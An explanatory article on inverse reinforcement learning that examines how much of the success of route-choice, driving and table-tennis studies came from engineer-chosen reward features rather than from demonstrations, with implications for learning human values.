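# Hand-specified and learned reward features in inverse reinforcement learning, and what they imply for learning human values

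## What reward features are and where engineers specify them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that take demonstrated behaviour, usually a person's, and infer a reward function under which that behaviour earns a high total reward. A reward function gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists had by then spent more than a decade estimating the preferences behind sequences of choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at closely related mathematics.

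A competent driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, avoids needless lane changes, and constantly trades these off against each other. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admit that they can drive well but cannot write down how much weight each of these should get. Engineers who tried usually adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. Because it is easier to demonstrate good driving than to specify the weights, Abbeel and Ng had an algorithm work them out from a recording of somebody driving.

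However, the two researchers supplied the list of considerations, and the algorithm worked out only the numbers. The same is true of the best-known applications of IRL. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction in The Gradient, includes reasoning about people's values among the problems that IRL might help with, but nobody has an agreed list of considerations for human values. How far the successes in driving, routing and robotics support the idea that IRL could help with values depends on how much of each success came from the list that people supplied.

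### Rewards as weighted sums

IRL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process with an unknown reward function. The process has states (where the cars are), actions (steer left, hold the lane) and probabilities for the state that follows each action. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states a person or expert encountered and the actions they took, which IRL treats as roughly good behaviour.

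A reward feature is a measurable property of a state or trajectory on which the reward may depend. The Gradient gives the example of a car's average speed, one number in place of a record of the car's position at every moment. In the standard form, the reward is a weighted sum of k such features:

R(s) = w · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

Engineers fix the features f in advance, and the algorithm fits the reward weights w. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and the research paper *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) both still introduce IRL this way, with a linear reward.

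Because the reward is a sum, a policy's total depends only on how much of each feature the policy accumulates. These amounts are its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later states count for less. The expected total reward of policy π is then w · μ(π). Now suppose that a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E. For any weights of length at most 1,

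|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

So the learner does as well as the demonstrator to within ε, whatever the demonstrator's weights are, without anyone having to discover them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works towards this condition in rounds. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no choice of weights leaves a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng point out that the final weights may be quite different from the demonstrator's, since the guarantee covers only performance.

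The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If the demonstrator cares about something outside the weighted sum, equal feature expectations no longer ensure equal performance. For example, two drivers can match in speed, lane and following distance while one of them passes cyclists at arm's length. Abbeel and Ng show that the learner falls short by at most an amount proportional to the largest error that the weighted sum makes in any state. This bound is somewhat reassuring when the omitted part is small, but we can't tell from the matched counts whether it is.

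### From matched counts to probabilities

Matching leaves a good deal open. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among the mixtures: take the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated counts and has the highest entropy, meaning that it favours no trajectory more than the matching requires. The result is a simple formula:

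P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where R(τ) = w · f(τ)

Here f(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all candidate trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A demonstrator who occasionally takes a worse route no longer contradicts the model. The formula is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes, as on a road network. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

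Fitting means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the counts that the current model predicts. If drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. Fitting ends when the two sets of counts agree, which brings back the matching condition, its guarantee and the proviso about linearity. A property that is absent from f has no entry in this difference, so no quantity of demonstrations can give it a weight of its own.

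### A worked example with two routes

Suppose that drivers choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and has 4 left turns. Route B takes 12 minutes and has none, and 73% of drivers take it. In the maximum entropy model the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward, an identity that Rawat and Rust also give for the logit models of economics. The log-odds here are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With c for the cost of a minute and t for the cost of a left turn,

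−12c − (−10c − 4t) = −2c + 4t = 1

If the penalty for each minute of driving is 0.5, the penalty for a left turn is also 0.5, so a driver would accept one extra minute to avoid one turn. But the analyst assumed the per-minute penalty rather than learning it from the drivers. If the analyst had assumed 0.1 instead, the penalty for a turn would be 0.3, and a driver would accept three extra minutes to avoid one.

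Leaving the choice to the algorithm does not help. If the fitting starts with both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split between the routes, with an average of 11 minutes and 2 left turns per trip. The actual drivers average 11.46 minutes and 1.08 left turns, so the gradient raises the weight on minutes and lowers the weight on turns, ending at c = −0.1 and t = 0.2. These values fit the 73% just as well, but they imply that drivers mildly enjoy spending time in traffic.

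The three answers give different predictions once conditions change. If roadworks add 4 minutes to route B, the model predicts that B's share drops to 27% with a minute at 0.5, and to 65% with a minute at 0.1. With the traffic-loving drivers, it rises to 80%. Rawat and Rust warn that an analyst who fixes part of the reward by a wrong assumption can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in a new environment. Data on other pairs of routes, with a different mix of minutes and turns, would determine c and t. But as long as the turns coincide with busy junctions, the data would not show which of the two drivers dislike.

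### Early hand-specified features

For the highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulator in which the learner's car moves at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car's five actions are to take one of three lanes or to leave the road on the left or the right. Five of the fifteen features indicate the lane, counting the two off-road strips, and the other ten give the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) later summarised these features as indicators for collision and for driving on the grass.

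One of the two researchers then drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding other cars first, while the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many as possible. The fitted weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The researchers judged qualitatively that the algorithm reproduced all five styles. The demonstrations were therefore enough to reverse the sign of the most important weight, but each style was a preference about lanes and nearby cars, which the fifteen features describe. A person also picked the final policy for each style by inspecting the candidates.

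Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recorded table tennis matches with motion capture and fitted a reward for where and how to return the ball. Their features include the region of the table where the ball bounces, its angles and speed, whether the shot is a smash (anything above 10 metres per second), the distance from the opponent's racket hand, and the closeness of the ball to the opponent's elbow. They chose these features by hand, and they note that an existing method for building features automatically also needs someone to name the relevant components first.

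Muelling and colleagues included an elbow feature because a ball played close to the body is harder to return. The fitted weight was negative, meaning that the winning player tended to avoid the elbow. The data corrected the engineers' hunch about the weight, but only because the engineers had specified the feature. The evidence is thin. The study had a single expert player, and the difference between that player and the weaker players was statistically significant under one fitting method (p = 0.03) but narrowly missed significance under another (p = 0.06).

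Another result from the same study is harder to interpret. One novice lost to the regular opponent 33 points to 17, yet scored almost the same as the expert on the fitted reward. This player may have chosen shots well but executed them badly. Or, as Muelling and colleagues concede, the list may have lacked the features that would have distinguished the novice from the expert.

### Specification outside the feature list

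The input representation, meaning the variables available to the reward function, can carry as much prior knowledge as any named feature. Muelling and colleagues left the ball's spin out of the state because they could not measure it well, and they chose racket surfaces that prevented spin, so no reward fitted to their data could depend on spin. Finn and colleagues replaced the feature list with a neural network. For a task in which a robot places a dish in a rack, though, the network's inputs were the gripper's position and speed relative to the target, so they already specified where the dish should go.

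The choice of candidate behaviours also matters. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model of taxi routes within a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", which made the computation faster and limited routes that go in circles. Muelling and colleagues searched only among the playing styles of people they had recorded. Whoever chooses the candidates in this way has already excluded absurd options, so the reward function only has to rank sensible ones, which is easier.

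Safety rules have a similar effect when the planner runs. If the planner discards every trajectory it predicts will end in a collision, the car may rarely crash even with a poor learned reward, so its safety record is weak evidence about what the reward captured.

Regularisers are penalties that steer the fitting towards some reward functions and away from others. Some only keep the weights small. Finn and colleagues used one that penalises any cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) that does not fall steadily during a demonstration. This suits tasks that consist of reaching an end state, such as putting a dish in a slot, much better than it would suit a task like keeping a patient comfortable. By choosing this penalty, the engineers assumed before the fitting began that the task involves steady progress towards a goal.

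### Four comparisons that measure the share of specification

A success does not by itself show which of these ingredients produced it. Four kinds of comparison help show which did, and published studies contain some of them, often by accident.

If a fitted reward and a hand-tuned reward use the same features, the difference between them is what the demonstrations added. Few published baselines use the same features as the fitted reward. Ziebart and colleagues compared their fitted reward with a rule that always predicts the fastest route, but the rule considers only travel time, while the fitted reward also uses road types, lanes and turns. Any gain over the rule therefore combines the effect of fitting with the effect of using more features.

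Engineers can also keep the features or inputs fixed and replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, such as a neural network. Finn and colleagues did this with a robot that pours almonds into a cup, and only the neural network produced a reward that worked. Both versions received the same inputs, so the difference shows that the weighted sum was too rigid, not that the network found a new consideration.

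A more direct way to test the list is to remove features and see whether performance holds up without them. Abbeel and Ng ran a version of this test in a toy grid world with 64 regions, only a few of which held any reward. When they gave the algorithm only the features for the rewarding regions, without telling it how much reward each held, it needed fewer demonstrations than when it had all 64 features.

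The most demanding comparison tests whether a learned reward transfers to conditions that the demonstrations did not cover. The three sets of route weights above, for example, are indistinguishable until the roadworks start. In an early case, the project page for *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows policies from three IRL methods, alongside the expert's own driving, on a stretch of highway not used in training. Such a result counts in favour of the learned reward only if every method uses the same inputs, candidate behaviours and safety rules. Otherwise, a careful planner can make up for a poor reward on the new road as it did on the old one.

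## Route choice: Pittsburgh taxis and Google Maps

Route choice is one of the few applications of IRL in which researchers have made several of these comparisons. A road map lists every available move, GPS records the moves drivers made, and a planner that minimises travel time provides a baseline without learned preferences. Two studies published 15 years apart used nearly the same set-up, one with 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and the other with Google Maps users around the world.

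### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

To test the maximum entropy model, Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. They matched the recordings to a map with more than 300,000 road segments, split them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

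The reward was a weighted sum of 22 counts. The map classified each road segment by road type, speed and number of lanes, and most of the counts were the miles of a route in each class. The rest were the number of times the route went straight on, turned left or right, or made a hard left or hard right. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, among other things. But safety and stress had no counts of their own and could affect the reward only through turns or certain kinds of road.

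For each test trip, the researchers gave the model the start and destination and compared the model's most likely route with the driver's. On average, the two routes shared 78.79% of their distance, and on 52.98% of trips at least 90% of the distance matched. For the fastest-route rule, which estimates travel time from each road's speed, the corresponding figures were 72.38% and 43.12%.

The rule therefore achieves most of the fitted model's accuracy without any demonstrations. A taxi driver with a passenger usually wants to arrive soon, and many trips presumably have only one sensible route. Fitting the 22 weights adds 6.4 percentage points to the distance matched and 9.9 points to the share of trips matched.

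Some of this gain may come from the fitting method and have little to do with preferences. Ziebart and colleagues also tested two other IRL methods that fit weighted sums. Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the driver's route beats every alternative by a clear margin, and it matched 75.29% of the distance. An action-based model, which assumes that drivers choose each turn according to the best route available after it, matched 77.74%. Changing only the fitting method therefore changes the score by up to 3.5 points, more than half of the gain over the fastest route.

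The methods differ in how they explain behaviour that is not perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them begin on the same road. The action-based model splits the first decision evenly, so it predicts that 50% of drivers will take the separate route and 25% will take each of the other two. Maximum entropy IRL predicts that a third will take each route. All three routes have the same reward, so the difference between the predictions does not reflect what drivers like, but one prediction will fit the recordings better.

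Anyone can read the fitted weights. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds, so every kind of turn and road has a value in time. The model also adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. This penalty could stand for junctions, traffic lights, or the effort of remembering a complicated route. If the city removed the traffic lights, whether the penalty still applied would depend on which of these it stood for.

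### Routing in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, extended the approach to the world's road network. Each of the 200 million states in their graph is a road segment, and each edge is a permitted move from one segment to the next. Each edge has a predicted travel time, estimated from historical traffic, and fixed properties such as distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and whether the road's name changes. The researchers mention hills, safety and scenery among the things travellers consider, but none of the features they name measures these directly.

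The demonstrations were trips that people made with the app's navigation on, with identifying details removed. The researchers relied on experts with at least five years of experience in curating routing databases to remove trips that contained loops, had poor GPS quality or were unusually long. They used about 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments.

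The app was suggesting a route during these trips. In their review of the field, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that routes selected by a platform do not necessarily reveal what the population prefers. A driver may follow the suggestion because they like the route or because they don't want to think about it.

Barnes and colleagues wanted a reward function because it makes the routing service fast. They can compute the reward of every edge once, store it, and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route between any two points. A learned policy would have to run at every junction for every request. Training is hard because each update requires working out where drivers would go under the current reward function. Maximum entropy IRL does this by considering every possible route, which is slow on a large graph.

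Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, does the expensive calculation only for the next H moves. One update for a recorded trip works as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, calculates for every segment s the highest reward v(s) that a driver can still collect on the way to the destination.
2. The method then revises these values H times. For each move a from s to a next segment s′, it sets Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s′), and then v(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). The new value counts all the ways to continue, with the good ones counting most.
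3. The values become probabilities: π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′). A simulated driver chooses moves with these probabilities for H steps and then follows the single best route to the destination.
4. From every segment along the recorded trip, the method calculates which edges the simulated driver would use. It repeats the calculation with the simulated driver forced to start with the move that the real driver made.
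5. The update raises the reward of edges that appear more often when the simulated driver copies the real move, and lowers the reward of edges that appear less often.

The method reduces to maximum margin planning when H is zero, to the action-based model when H is one, and to maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit. These are the three methods compared in Pittsburgh. Barnes and colleagues got the most accurate routes with H at 10, and training ran 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering all the nearby options and only roughly estimating the rest of the journey.

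The new algorithm improved accuracy very little, however, and the form of the reward function mattered far more. With the largest reward model and driving data from nine test metros, the algorithm matched 50.30% of trips exactly, against 50.07% for maximum entropy IRL (p = 0.051).

### Where the accuracy came from

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function, which they call an expert, for each. They compared three forms of reward. A linear reward has 3,900 parameters across all regions. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 18 units, has 144,000. The largest reward has one parameter for every edge on the map, 360 million in total. A regulariser keeps each of these parameters close to zero unless fitting the demonstrations requires a different value.

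The table shows the results for the nine metros, which include Syracuse, Cologne, Cairo and Manila. An exact match means the route with the highest reward is identical to the driver's. Overlap is the number of edges the two routes share, divided by the number of edges in either route.

| Reward | Driving, exact match | Driving, overlap | Two-wheelers, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.34% | 65.66% | 45.06% |
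| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.74% | 68.23% | 44.75% |
| Fitted linear reward | 45.52% | 69.65% | 49.43% |
| Neural network | 46.26% | 69.55% | 50.00% |
| Per-edge parameters | 49.26% | 70.95% | 54.08% |
| Neural network plus per-edge parameters | 50.30% | 70.86% | 55.64% |

In the Google Maps study, choosing the fastest route gives about 80% as many exact matches as the best model. In Pittsburgh, it gave about 81% of the fitted model's figure for trips with at least 90% of the distance matched. The two studies count matches differently, so the agreement is partly luck, but in both, a single well-chosen feature, travel time, predicts most of what the best model can. Google's travel-time estimates were themselves the product of a good deal of work on predicting traffic.

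Engineers had also tuned penalties by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. These penalties raise the exact-match rate by 2.4 percentage points for cars but slightly lower it for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, perhaps because moped riders don't mind some roads that car drivers dislike.

Fitting a linear reward to the demonstrations adds another 2.78 points for cars. This gain closely, but not exactly, measures what demonstrations contribute when people have already chosen the features, because the researchers received the penalties as a finished formula and could not see every feature that went into it.

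Replacing the weighted sum with the neural network adds only 0.74 points. With 360,000 test trips, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap score drops slightly. The network could combine the features in ways that a weighted sum cannot, for instance by penalising a narrow road more when it is also unpaved, but this helped little. A larger network might have improved the result more.

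The per-edge parameters, which ignore road properties, are the most successful learned component in the study. Adding them to the neural network contributes 4.04 points of the total 7.56-point gain over the hand-tuned penalties, and on their own they achieve 86% of that gain.

The headline gains over the hand-tuned penalties are 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In the worldwide driving model, exact matches rose by 6.75 percentage points, from 42.83% to 49.58%. Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so that figure comes only from the test metros, where exact matches rose by 10.9 points. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the 16–24% range as an improvement "at a global scale".

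The hand-tuned baseline is also the starting point for every learned model in the table. The linear reward and the neural network began training within 2% of it, and the per-edge parameters began at zero, as corrections to it. The study therefore measures how much demonstrations improve on years of engineering. The table doesn't show how well IRL would do with the same demonstrations but without that engineering.

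### One parameter per road

In the combined model, the reward of an edge e is

r(e) = g(x(e)) + θ(e)

where x(e) stands for the edge's features, g is the neural network and θ(e) is the edge's own parameter. No engineer decided which edges deserved a correction, or how large it should be. In this sense the corrections are learned. But θ(e) isn't a learned feature in the usual sense either, because it does not describe any property that another road could share. If drivers avoid a particular street because it is badly lit, the parameter records that they avoid this street. It contains nothing about lighting, and it offers no help with a badly lit street on the other side of town.

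In one example from Nottingham, Google's map marked a stretch of road as private property because it has a gate, so the baseline penalized it heavily. The gate is never closed, and drivers went through it, but the baseline predicted a long detour along a narrow road. The per-edge model learned a large positive correction for the gated stretch, and its predicted route matched the route drivers took.

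In Spokane the map had the opposite error. It showed a stretch of road blocked by flexible posts as open to cars, and the model learned a large negative correction for it. In Syracuse the model learned a correction for a segment that is closed only occasionally. Barnes and colleagues found these places by looking at the largest per-edge corrections in each region, so at least some of the largest corrections that IRL learned made up for errors in the map.

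These repairs are useful for giving directions but misleading as evidence about preferences. Drivers in Nottingham take the gated road because they know it is open, which the map does not show, and not because they especially like it. If Google corrected the map without retraining the reward, the bonus would remain and make the road look better than it is.

Tran and colleagues argue for keeping such facts separate from the reward from the start. In their view, whether a road is open belongs in the description of the environment, and the reward should only rank the options that exist. They warn that a flexible reward can otherwise absorb constraints, measurement errors and congestion, and still predict behaviour well. Barnes and colleagues expect their own model to learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, despite their efforts to clean the data.

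Learning a separate parameter for each edge also takes an enormous number of demonstrations. At about 100 segments each, 110 million trips give roughly 11 billion passages, or around 30 per parameter, though busy roads get far more than quiet ones. Because drivers repeatedly face the same junctions, a model can succeed without representing why people avoid a road. Few other human choices are repeated so often under nearly identical conditions, and there are no demonstrations of situations that nobody has faced before.

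The size of a correction also doesn't show how strongly drivers prefer a road, because the per-edge parameters are good at ranking the right route first but poor at estimating how likely the alternatives are. Used alone, they make the demonstrated trips improbable. Their average negative log-likelihood for driving (lower is better) is 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear reward and 2.9 for the combined model.

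The learned rewards are partly local even without per-edge parameters. When Barnes and colleagues tested each regional expert in the other regions, its accuracy dropped. They attribute this to local preferences and conclude that a reward trained in one small area would generalise poorly to the rest of the world. Local preferences are a plausible explanation because driving habits vary, but map quality also varies, and local mapmakers might differ in what they count as a major road or a poor surface. If so, the same weights would mean different things in different places, even if drivers everywhere had the same preferences.

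### Neural rewards in Shanghai and Tokyo

The neural network in Google Maps was small and contributed little. A study from Shanghai seems to have had a different result. In *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice Modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) trained a neural reward on taxi trips in a part of the city with 712 road links. Their reward is context-dependent, meaning the value of a move can change with the destination.

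Zhao and Liang used adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One generates routes, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The second network contains the reward function, so a move earns a high reward when it looks like something a real driver would do.

Zhao and Liang used recursive logit as the linear comparison. It is a standard model from transport economics in which a driver picks one road link after another. Tran and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions, it has the same mathematical structure as maximum entropy IRL for routes. Zhao and Liang also tested path-size logit, in which a driver chooses from a short list of complete routes and the model corrects for overlap between them.

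Each model's error was measured by edit distance, the number of links that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the predicted route into a real one, divided by the length of the real one. On trips to 664 destinations, the neural reward had an average edit distance of 0.200. This was 39% below the 0.328 of recursive logit, the linear link-by-link model, and 30% below the 0.287 of path-size logit, which is also linear. On destinations absent from the training data, the neural reward scored 0.194 after training on 10,000 trips, against 0.351 for recursive logit and 0.264 for path-size logit. With only 100 training trips, it still had a lower error than both, though its lead over path-size logit was narrow (0.248 against 0.264).

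The neural reward clearly predicts better, but the models did not receive the same inputs. Recursive logit used properties of individual links. For the neural reward, Zhao and Liang also calculated the shortest distance from each link to the destination, the number of turns along that path, and the kinds of road it uses. When they removed these destination features in a revised version of the paper, the edit distance rose from 0.228 to 0.829, and many generated routes circled without reaching the destination.

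The destination features matter so much because of the training method. A planner that searches the road network can compute which moves lead to the destination. Adversarial IRL has to learn this by trial and error, using the distance to the destination to measure its progress. When Zhao and Liang analysed the trained reward, this distance had by far the largest influence. Much of the reward therefore reflects the known fact that drivers try to reach their destination, and we can learn less from it about what they care about on the way.

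The same paper tests more directly whether a neural network helps. Zhao and Liang replaced the linear function in path-size logit with a neural network, but the model still chose from a short list of routes. On the trips to 664 destinations, the edit distance stayed at 0.287. On a smaller set of trips to a single destination, it fell from 0.211 to 0.207. Zhao and Liang attribute these results to the short list, since a model cannot predict a route missing from it. If they are right, much of the neural reward's advantage came from removing that restriction and from the destination features. The experiments do not show how much the network contributed by itself.

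Good prediction also doesn't require a reward function when there is plenty of data. Behavioural cloning, which learns to copy each recorded move, reached 0.207 on unseen destinations after 10,000 training trips, close to adversarial IRL's 0.194. With 100 training trips, its result worsened to 0.557. Learning a reward seems to help most when demonstrations are scarce. This is encouraging for uses of IRL outside traffic, where demonstrations usually are scarce, although the reward model in this experiment also used hand-made destination features.

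In the linear model for Shanghai, the most important feature was whether a link is a "living street", a residential street where cars must go slowly. Zhao and Liang suspect that this feature simply reflects the time lost on such streets. Its weight would be the same whether drivers dislike going slowly or want to leave residents in peace.

Zhao and Liang also tried giving the model a list of numbers for each driver, which the network learned from that driver's past trips. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, this reduced the edit distance from 0.245 to 0.223. Each list applies to only one driver, just as Google's per-edge parameters each apply to only one edge, and the model needs plenty of data on a driver to learn the list.

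A more recent design keeps the linear reward and adds a neural network to capture what that reward misses. Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, combined recursive logit with a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring roads. On a large set of trips in Tokyo, the combination predicted routes more accurately than existing models. It was also more accurate on later periods and on destinations kept out of training. Modellers can still read the weights in the linear part, and a setting in the training objective determines how much accuracy they give up to do so.

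The network may predict better in Tokyo because it corrects a known weakness of plain logit models, rather than because it discovered something drivers care about. Ma and Seo designed it partly for that purpose. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which are nearly identical. A plain logit model assigns each a third of the traffic. If one of the two similar routes closes, the model predicts that half of all drivers will take each remaining route, although most of the displaced drivers would in reality switch to the other similar route. A network that uses information about neighbouring roads can learn this pattern of substitution, which improves the prediction even though the model's account of what drivers value stays the same. Ma and Seo acknowledge that the added component makes the model's account of behaviour less transparent.

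### Closed roads and other cities

A closed road, a new toll or an unfamiliar city tests whether a routing reward transfers. Zhao and Liang simulated a closure by removing one link from the Shanghai network and using the trained models to generate new routes. The neural reward's routes looked sensible, but the researchers could not score them because they had no record of how real drivers responded to such a closure. Their test on unseen destinations is informative, but it uses the same streets and the same six days of April 2015.

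Tran and colleagues find that this is typical. They judge the evidence to be strongest for planning on large networks and for rewards that depend on context, and thin for responses to actual interventions and for transfer between networks. For models that attach information to particular places, they recommend testing on regions and networks absent from the training data, to distinguish transfer from memorisation. Google's per-edge parameters cannot be tested this way, because none have been learned for the edges of a new city.

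They illustrate the difficulty with a driver who takes a detour around a toll road. The driver may want to save money, have to drop a child off at school, or not know that the toll road exists. The road may be congested or closed to that vehicle, or the GPS recording may have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit the detour under any of these explanations, but each implies a different response if the toll changes.

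Tran and colleagues propose specifying more by hand. They would put closed roads, opening hours and vehicle access into the description of what is possible, and model GPS errors separately. Time and money would remain in a linear part of the reward, with restrictions on the signs or sizes of their weights. A neural network would handle the remainder, with penalties to stop it from absorbing the effects of time and money. Somebody still has to know which constraints exist. On a road network, most of them are on the map, although some, like the gate in Nottingham, are not. Constraints are harder to see in models of how people spend a whole day, which the review also covers. An apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare duties or a lack of usable transport.

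## Driving: scored trajectories in Las Vegas and cost maps from laser scans

Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, built a planner for Las Vegas that identifies the available options separately from ranking them, much as Tran and colleagues recommend for routes. Its engineers wrote the code that proposes trajectories and rejects dangerous ones, and used IRL only to score the rest. Researchers at the University of Oxford had earlier relied much more on learning. They trained networks to turn laser scans into maps of where a vehicle should drive, without naming features such as kerbs or walls, and then found reasons to add some hand-written knowledge.

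### One planning cycle on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present Motional's planner, DriveIRL, as the first learned planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL. The planner does not work from camera images. Other software has already located the car on a detailed map, detected the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and supplied a route that specifies the lanes to follow. From this description and the last second of driving, DriveIRL plans as follows:

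1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories in a typical scene. Each follows the route at a constant acceleration, ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted from the centre of its lane, the trajectory steers it back along one of a fixed set of curves.
2. A hand-written safety filter checks each proposal. It assumes that the car follows the proposal for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². If the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter discards the proposal.
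3. The planner calculates six groups of features for each remaining trajectory, and a neural network with about 88,700 parameters converts them into a score.
4. The car's control system follows the trajectory with the highest score.

The filter already encodes assumptions about how to drive. If the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 10 metres per second, a proposal to hold that speed passes only if the gap is at least 17 metres, whatever following distance the demonstrators preferred.

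Engineers also designed all six feature groups:

- time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit another road user, calculated at several points along the trajectory and capped at four seconds
- following information: the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's speed, and the difference between the two speeds
- maximum jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt
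- maximum sideways acceleration
- continuity, which joins the proposed positions, headings, speeds and accelerations to those of the past second
- the car's speed relative to the speed limit

Time to collision and the car-following information require a forecast of where other road users will be. Phan-Minh and colleagues forecast cars' positions with the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula that sets a vehicle's speed according to the gap in front of it. They assume pedestrians keep moving at a constant velocity.

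The network first processes each feature group separately. It then adjusts the result for each group in the light of the others and adds up the six results:

r(τ) = w₁y₁(τ) + … + w₆y₆(τ)

The last step is still a weighted sum, but each y is a learned function of the hand-specified features. Training uses the maximum entropy formula from the Pittsburgh study. The total Z is easy to compute here because it covers only the generator's proposals, not every possible way of driving.

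The demonstrations came from a dataset of about 556 hours, divided into 182,032 clips of 11 seconds. Three fifths of the clips went into training. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well, so they left out clips in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. The car drove straight in about 90% of the remaining clips and did not move in 29%.

A human driver's path rarely matches a proposal exactly, so the researchers trained the network to prefer the closest proposal, after removing any that might be unsafe. If a driver left little safety margin, the network learned from a more cautious trajectory than the driver's. When the researchers skipped this removal step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. So some of the caution DriveIRL appears to have learned comes from a rule that engineers applied to the demonstrations, and that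 caution remains even when the safety filter is off.

### Removing one feature group at a time

Phan-Minh and colleagues measured each feature group's contribution by training versions of the network without it. They tested each version on 1,000 clips in a simulator, where the car drives for ten seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Safety and comfort are scores from 0 to 1. The distance column gives the average distance in metres from the human driver's path, plus a penalty for facing a different direction.

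| Feature group left out | Safety | Comfort | Distance from human | Collisions | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.840 | 2.29 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 2.68 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Following information | 0.862 | 0.817 | 2.83 | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Maximum jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 2.20 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 2.30 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
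| Continuity | 0.901 | 0.697 | 2.91 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Speed limit | 0.881 | 0.809 | 2.48 | 0.2% | 2.8% |

Without the time-to-collision feature, the car hits a vehicle in 55 of the 1,000 clips instead of one. The network still receives the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed, and dividing the distance by the speed difference gives a rough time to collision, but it did not learn an adequate substitute from more than 300 hours of demonstrations. This may be partly because the hand-specified feature covers all road users, including a car that cuts in from the side, while the distance and speed difference cover only the vehicle ahead.

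Continuity also clearly matters, since comfort falls sharply without it. Phan-Minh and colleagues conclude that every group is important, but some of the evidence is weaker. A rise in collisions from 0.1% to 0.5% means five clips instead of one. Leaving out maximum jerk reduces safety more than comfort and brings the car slightly closer to the human's path, which is surprising for a comfort feature. Chance differences between training runs could explain results like these.

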